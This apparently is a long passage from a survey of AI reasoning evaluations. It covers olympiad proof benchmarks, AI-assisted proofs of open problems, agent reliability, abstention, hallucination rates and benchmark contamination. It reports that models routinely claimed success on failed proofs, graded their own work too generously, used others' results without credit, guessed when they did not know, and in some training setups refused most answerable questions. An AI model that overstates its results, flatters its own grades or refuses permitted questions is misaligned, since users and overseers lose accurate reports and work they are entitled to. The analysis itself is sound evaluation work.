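| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 30% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
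| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |

In 2025, seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Flawed logic was the most common error, and o3-mini often dismissed crucial steps as trivial. Models also asserted that patterns in small cases always held, which may be enough to find a numerical answer but is not a proof. Most models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find. The models were better at calculation, and nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem succeeded, all by lengthy algebra. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whether or not they had.

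These errors fit how developers train reasoning models. Training that rewards only the final answer, as R1-Zero's did, does not penalize gaps in the argument. One problem was to find all whole numbers k with a certain property. The open model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but gave "2" as its final answer, apparently treating the problem as one with a single number as its answer.

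The low scores may therefore be due more to the difficulty of writing proofs than to the problems being new. Petrov and colleagues had no matching set of older problems to separate the two effects. They mention a parallel study in which somewhat older models also struggled to prove olympiad results, even though those problems could have been in the training data.

For the 2026 exam, Dekoninck and colleagues had a model draft the marking schemes, then heavily revised most of them. Three models marked each proof, and the lowest mark counted. People then reviewed every solution, though they relied on the models to spot errors in the two geometry problems. This review was needed because models can grade too generously. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 86%, compared with 74% after human review. A year earlier, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9.

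Some models in the table came out after the exam they took. GPT-5.5 was released about a month after the 2026 exam, so its developer could in principle have trained it on the solutions. This is very unlikely for GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month as the exam and scored 95%. The comparable figure for 2025 is just under 5%, or 25% including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out at about the time of the exam. Six problems are too few to rank similar models, and one year's exam may be easier than another's, but neither the small number of problems nor a difference in difficulty can explain a rise of this size.

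### Gold medals at the international olympiad

The IMO also has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model each scored 35 of 42 points (83%), enough for a gold medal. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. *MathArena* (2025), the first paper on the testing platform that Dekoninck and colleagues run, reports that publicly available models all scored below 40%.

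Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that Deep Think's IMO result was not very surprising. At the time of the 2025 USAMO, o3-mini already seemed to have much of what it needed for one of the harder problems, which Deep Think later solved. On this view, the medal came from small improvements on a familiar kind of problem. The rapid rise in USAMO scores is consistent with this, since models can gain many points at once by learning to complete nearly correct arguments.

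A year later, gold no longer required an unreleased model from a leading company. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, officially scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold threshold. The system received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same exam with a stricter standard, under which a proof scored nothing if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs with two kinds of agent software. The choice of software also affected scores, as GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, scored 20.7 points with its developer's software and 32.0 with AutoFyn's. All six problems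 were equally new to every model, so novelty alone does not explain the failures on Problem 3, which also reflect its difficulty.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Research questions are less formulaic than exam questions. For *First Proof* (2026), eleven researchers, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, chose ten questions that had arisen in their own work. They had solved each one but had not put the proof online. Each question was stated precisely, so the test covered only the last stage of research and left out choosing a question and finding a framework for it.

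The organizers published the first batch of questions in February 2026 and their own solutions a week later. They set no rules and did not grade the attempts, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), so the first batch has no official score. For the second batch of ten questions, they tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. All four used models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that experts refereed the proofs for correctness and writing quality.

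According to the summary in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), for at least seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. This figure combines the systems' results, so one system could have solved all seven, or each could have solved about two. On three problems, a system found a different argument from the one the mathematicians knew. But several solutions used other people's results with so little credit that referees would have called it plagiarism in a human author. A model can evidently rely heavily on published work even when the answer to a problem is unpublished.

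Dekoninck and colleagues now test models mainly on questions from recent research papers. Each ArXivMath question has a definite answer, such as a number or formula. The benchmark gets new questions every month and drops old ones after three months. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that had just settled an open problem. ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The models can run calculations but have no internet access.

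| Model | ArXivMath, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 17.0% |

The scores on ArXivMath are remarkable, given that researchers had been working on these questions shortly before. However, a model can find an answer by calculating small cases or guessing a pattern, without being able to prove it. ArXivLean requires a proof, but the model must also write it in formal code, so the gap between the columns does not measure how often a correct answer lacked a proof. The ArXivLean organizers also keep only results whose proofs they think a model could reasonably write in Lean, and without this filter the models score close to zero.

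On the full current set, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%, while GPT-5, a year older, scores a little under 20%. These totals are partly estimates, because a statistical model fills in scores for questions that an AI model has not attempted. They also include BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models claim to prove false statements. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise, because models almost always do about as well on questions published after their release as on questions published before it.

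### Three open problems solved in 2026

An open problem has no existing solution, not even an unpublished one. Three cases from the second half of 2026 differ in how much people contributed and in how others checked the result.

The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points and links in which no single link is the only connection between two parts. It holds that in every such network, one can choose loops that together use each link exactly twice. For example, the corners and edges of a triangular pyramid form such a network, and the loops around its four faces use each edge twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than fifty years.

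GPT-5.6 Sol proved a 50-year-old mathematical conjecture in July 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that people chose the problem and told the model not to give up. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Howlett that the proof was surprisingly short, so specialists can read and check it in the ordinary way. Its shortness also suggests that people could have found the proof some time ago, although that alone does not show how original the idea was.

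The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a key idea near the end, but that he chose the direction of the search, beginning with an easier setting and then trying one in which two approaches might combine.

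The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A program cannot judge whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that experts have to check this themselves. The organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library have since endorsed it as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

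The novelty of the method is much harder to establish. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes the general point that checking a proof establishes the result, but its novelty and the human contribution need separate evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, that evidence so far comes mostly from Alpöge's own account.

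An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing counterexamples in six papers dated 4 December 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. The papers total about 465 pages and take two routes, one using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, and the other counting objects called monopoles.

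A Lean proof by the monopole route establishes that a counterexample exists. It does not cover the papers' broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). OpenAI warns that some of the results without a formal proof may contain problems.

In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized the first route as part of a research programme that Morrison had helped to develop. It relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined to turn Khovanov homology into a tool for studying four-dimensional spaces. People had suggested possible uses for this tool, and the model made it work on the central problem. Morrison is now organizing a Lean proof of this route as well.

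### Successes without a count of attempts

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen, because none of the three problems had been solved before. The results are consistent with the weaker claim that models succeed by combining known methods, which fits Morrison's account well. But much human mathematics also combines known methods, and the small models in OMEGA mostly failed at this form of generalization.

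The results do not show how often a model would solve the next open problem, because developers rarely publish their failures. When a developer reports three solved problems, readers usually cannot tell whether the model made ten attempts or ten thousand.

Failures are also unusually easy to discard in mathematics, because a developer can check a proof before announcing it. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof in 500 attempts, and the public sees only the success. This is pass@k with k = 500, whereas a user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting a proof.

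A famous result can also take a lot of effort. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to another major problem, and they built on earlier human research, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026).

A few projects report failures. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on its collection of open problems, and the model solved none. It made some new observations about one problem, but the problem's author had expected observations of that kind and thought them fairly uninteresting.

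Jenne and colleagues ran a larger test. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved ones, starting from Sol's attempts, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest.

| Pass | Conjectures tried | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples | Median cost per conjecture |
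|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

The models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 84% of these passed a review by a new instance of the same model. The solutions that passed cover just over half of the sample, and the cost was typically at most a few dollars per conjecture. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading this fraction as the share of open problems solved. No experts checked the solutions, and a new instance of the same model may miss the mistakes that the first one made.

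Many of the solutions are also less impressive than the total suggests. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording in the conjecture, such as a single-point network that the authors had surely meant to exclude. In the first two passes, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the surviving counterexamples as ones a specialist would routinely try. Some conjectures had already been proved in later papers, which the first model could have found by searching the web. Authors also publish conjectures that nobody has seriously tried to prove, so a random conjecture may be far easier than a famous one.

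The last pass produced fewer solutions but more substantial ones. All 17 passed the review. Five of the six counterexamples needed a non-obvious choice, and seven of the 11 proofs built on work from earlier attempts. The final attempts at the 75 conjectures that remained unsolved typically contained eight smaller results with proofs and looked almost finished. However, longer attempts were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. In one case, GPT-6 Astra Pro reported that the central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

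## Consistency across attempts and recognition of failure

Mathematicians can check a model's proof before they rely on it. Most other work gets no such check, so users need a model that succeeds every time at a task it can do and warns them when it may be wrong. An average score doesn't show whether a model does either.

### Five runs of every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete multi-step tasks from two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require browsing the web and working with files. The tasks from τ-bench simulate an airline's customer service, where the model changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the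 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and, after the models finished, asked them how confident they were. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What it covers | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
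| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Already high for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Closer match, but mixed results on separating the two |
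| Safety | How often a model breaks rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations |

To measure how consistent a model's outcomes are, the researchers score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds, and average the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. A model that solves every problem nine times in ten would score 0.64 over many runs, while one that always solves the same 90% of problems and always fails the rest would score 1. An early preprint of the study miscalculated this measure, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

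Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. The models tended to take the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate.

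The score rose slowly partly because most models already coped well with tool failures and changed formats. These two measures make up two ninths of the total, and they had little room to rise.

A model can also become less consistent as it improves. Suppose an old model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 1. A newer model always solves the same 50 and solves each of the others half the time. Its accuracy is 75%, but its consistency is only 0.5, even though it does at least as well on every task. Its failures are harder for users to predict, but few would call it half as reliable. The same effect may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest instead that large models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

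Randomness settings may also have made newer models look less consistent than older ones. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero where they could. Developers don't let users change it for reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. People who use these models do encounter this inconsistency, but it can't be fairly compared with that of older models run at zero temperature.

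The predictability score has the opposite bias, because it can rise without the model getting better at recognizing its failures. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A model that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79. If its success rate and stated confidence both rise to 95%, it scores 0.95. Its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the failures in either case, because it is the same for every problem.

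The separate measures are therefore more informative than the total. The most worrying one is whether a model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. This generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the most recent models. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Earlier models had shown similar swings on equivalent versions of the Alice problem.

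The researchers didn't choose either set of tasks to be unfamiliar, and both have been public since at least 2024. Reliability on unfamiliar tasks may well be lower. Stated confidence was somewhat less informative on the harder GAIA tasks, but harder tasks are not necessarily less familiar.

### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good answer, and a reliable model should say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary information, and others rested on false premises, depended on opinion or involved outdated facts. A question with missing information might ask how long a 100-kilometre journey takes without giving the speed.

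Using a larger model helped little. Training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train these models most.

The rewards used in such training are a likely explanation. When a program checks only the final answer, as it did for R1-Zero, a response of "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so in their answers, which is consistent with training that never rewards such an admission.

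*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) used news questions to test whether models decline to answer when they don't know. One set of questions dated from 2023, and the other from August to December 2025, after all the models' training data ended. The paper compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from them in three ways.

| Models | Late-2025 questions declined |
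|---|---|
| Chat models | 24.52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 16.66% |
| After distillation from a stronger reasoning model | 8.15% |
| After imitating written chains of thought | 77.39% |

The last group appears the most cautious because its models refused almost everything, including 73.55% of the 2023 questions, whether or not they could have known the answer. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate from 0.52% to 15.77% on a set of simple moral questions that models should have answered, so it did not always make them bolder.

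The two sets of news questions separate known facts from unknown ones less well than their dates suggest. The chat models answered 6.31% of the 2023 questions correctly and 5.22% of the later ones. Marking required an exact match, which lowers both figures, but the models probably knew few of the answers in either set. The models were also small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

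Both studies test missing knowledge as well as reasoning. A model cannot work out by reasoning who won an election held after its training ended, so how it handles such a question provides little evidence of whether it can detect a mistake in its own argument.

### Guessing when a fact is missing

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. Models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

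The test measures guessing by what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The next table converts the October rates into shares of all questions. Opus's accuracy is calculated from its hallucination rate and its overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

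| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

Leaving aside partly correct answers, when they gave an answer, Opus was right about 79% of the time and Argon about 96%. But Opus gave about 17 more right answers per hundred questions. Opus would suit someone who can check its answers, but otherwise Argon would be safer.

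The overall score adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that guesses on half the questions it can't answer is therefore either overestimating its chances or ignoring the instruction to answer only when confident, but the guessing rate alone doesn't show which.

A change in the test complicates comparisons with earlier models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that the new version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions. The table lists hallucination rates from both versions. The September figures for the original test come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the rate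 for Claude 4.1 Opus follows from its accuracy and overall score.

| Model | Original test | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 59% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | About 49% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 11% |

OpenAI's rate fell by 30 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, then rose by nine points with GPT-6.2 Astra. The rise is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of each rate would be about 1.6 points if each model missed about 1,000 of the 3,000 questions. Google's rate also rose from Argon to Carbon, while accuracy improved by ten points.

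Anthropic's rate hardly changed between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Opus 5.5, but wrong answers fell from about 31% of all questions to about 17%. This is because accuracy rose from 36% to about 65%, which left fewer questions to guess on. The two models answered different sets of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between versions, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

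Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model that month, so the two organizations cannot have been measuring the same thing.

### Confidence in unfamiliar reasoning

A model that is good at recognizing which facts it doesn't know may still be bad at recognizing when its reasoning has failed. In the 2025 olympiad test, models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, even though most of their proofs were wrong.

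To check whether a model's confidence drops when a problem becomes unfamiliar, a tester could give it two versions of the same planning problems, one with ordinary names and one with random strings, and ask how confident it is in each plan. Suppose the model succeeded on 90% of the first set and 50% of the second but stated 90% confidence on both. Its confidence would be accurate on the familiar problems and 40 points too high on the unfamiliar ones, but combining the results would show only moderate overconfidence.

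Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence but did not compare familiar with unfamiliar reasoning problems. Kini and colleagues separated older questions from newer ones but measured refusals on factual questions. Neither study can therefore show whether a reasoning model can detect that a problem is unlike those it was trained on.

### A test on which newer models did no better

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No program can check such a judgement, so the task differs from the mathematics and code that developers mostly train reasoning models on.

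Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were highly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time.

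In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in roughly 95% of tests. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range, and almost all the other models scored within it. Baig and colleagues tested about 20 models, and if all of them had guessed, an average of one would score outside the range.

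The test is too small to detect modest differences between older and newer models, but it can rule out a large improvement, because a model that matched the researchers' 77% would almost never score near 50%. Some of the difficulty may come from how the test presents the proposals. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each proposal answered it.

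## How a reported improvement is checked

A developer may cite a higher test score as evidence that its new model reasons better on unfamiliar problems. Testers can check whether the score rose for another reason: the training data contained the test problems, the test marks some answers wrongly, the new model had more time or better tools, or the increase was due to chance.

### New questions to match an old test

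One check for contamination is to write new questions as similar as possible to those in a public test and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the collection of school problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the answer, and 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed. The researchers discarded more problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

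"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" describes several tests of whether its new problems were comparable to those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, but only 14 people took part, which is too few to rule out a modest difference in difficulty. Two old models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

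Newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each set and 80% accuracy, chance could produce a difference of about 3 points, so the largest drops are real but the smallest may not be. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so it had not just memorized answers.

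Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not the test has leaked. They also found that leaked text only partly explains the drops. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and their scores hardly dropped, while another model's score dropped a lot with little sign that it had seen the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K.

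GSM1k contains new problems of a very familiar type, and all the models tested on it predate o1. Its results show that leaked test problems did not explain the best models' scores in 2024, but they do not show how those models handled unfamiliar problems.

### Contamination audits of reasoning models

Researchers often use Qwen2.5 models for reinforcement learning experiments. Training these models with random rewards improved their scores on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, but did little for Llama models. This was puzzling because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. To test whether the models had memorized the problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave them the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with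 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, it could not complete any of the problems this way.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. The earlier improvement had apparently come from making memorized answers easier to retrieve.

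A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen, because many AIME problems end with a phrase such as "Find m+n". Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens with seven open models and the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly when given 80% of the text, but none when given 60%, so this effect does not undermine Wu and colleagues' main figure.

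The completion test also misses contamination. DeepSeek trained small reasoning models from the Qwen2.5-Math models, and these recalled barely more of MATH-500 than unrelated models did. They may have forgotten the wording of the questions but still benefited from having seen them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by contaminating a model on purpose. Training on test questions with worked solutions raised the model's average score by 8.8 points more than clean training did. At that point, the best detection method could rank a seen question above an unseen one about 89% of the time. A short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems then made the contamination harder to detect with every method, but the model still scored 5 points higher than one that had never seen the test. A clean result for a finished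 reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the test.

Auditors have even less information about commercial models. *FrontierOR* (2026), a test of algorithm design based on research papers, gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the problem and method. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing 57.2% of the papers, far more than any other model. But removing suspect tasks left its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the test's measures unchanged at 0.11, so recognizing papers evidently did not account for that lead.

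A lower score on newer problems does not prove contamination, meaning that the model saw the older ones in training. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model whose training data ended in July 2024 solved 58.5% of older AIME problems but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 11 of the 30 newer problems and got all 11 right. The drop came from attempts that never reached an answer, though the model may have finished more of the older problems partly because it had seen them.

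### What text searches miss

Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training passages that share text with a test, such as 13 words in a row. This does not remove problems that have different wording but the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these semantic duplicates. For example, one problem in the programming test MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a function that does the same thing but has different names and comments.

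The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in that data for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a harder programming test. They then applied filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have described publicly. No filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure how much near-copies of test problems in training data raise scores, researchers trained models on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on the half not used in training still rose by 10 to 11 points when the reworded problems made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate. Training on reworded problems mostly did not improve scores on related tests, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance.

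Whether this should count as contamination is debatable. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, and for many purposes it is, but it undermines a claim about unfamiliar problems. The gains also extended to problems with no duplicate in the training data, so keeping the test secret would not prevent them.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

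SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

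The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set, or about 82 tasks. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Above 84%, a model could gain mainly by guessing the missing requirements or remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's chain of thought referred to the software version that had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes from memory.

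OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the other 362 probably have fewer flaws. It also published examples of memorized fixes but did not estimate how many points they added, so nobody can correct the old scores. The two faults partly offset each other, because bad tests understate progress and memorized fixes overstate it. OpenAI no longer reports this score and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

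### Equal budgets and best settings

Even on a sound test, two scores are comparable only if the models worked under similar conditions. One such condition is the amount of reasoning. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The harness also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9%.

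An invented example shows how the budget affects the comparison.

| Budget per problem | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 41% |
| $1 | 55% | 65% |
| $10 | 56% | 80% |

At $0.10 a problem, the newer model is barely better than the older one, but it leads by 24 points when each runs at its best setting. The equal-budget comparison shows which model makes better use of limited resources, while the comparison at best settings shows how much each can do regardless of cost. A developer who compared the newer model at $10 a problem with the older one at $0.10 would report a gain of 40 points, although the older model could have gained 16 of those from the larger budget alone.

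A "medium" effort setting may allow different amounts of reasoning in different generations of models. To give each model the same budget, testers can instead fix the number of tokens, the cost or the time.

The same model can also get different scores depending on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 tasks, and a tester runs the whole test five times. The average score will be about 50%, and the best of the five runs will typically be about 55%. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the score will be about 97%.

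Sometimes it is unclear which model a score describes. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, and Fable 5's score included those answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, only one of which credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

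### Chance and paired comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger set that the tester could have used. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 120 tasks at 50% accuracy, the margin is about 9 points. For the difference between two independent results of this kind, it is √2 times as large, or about 12.65 points. A newer model that scored 60% where the older one scored 50% might therefore be no better.

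If both models answered the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question. The table shows two ways the older model could solve 60 of 120 questions and the newer one 72.

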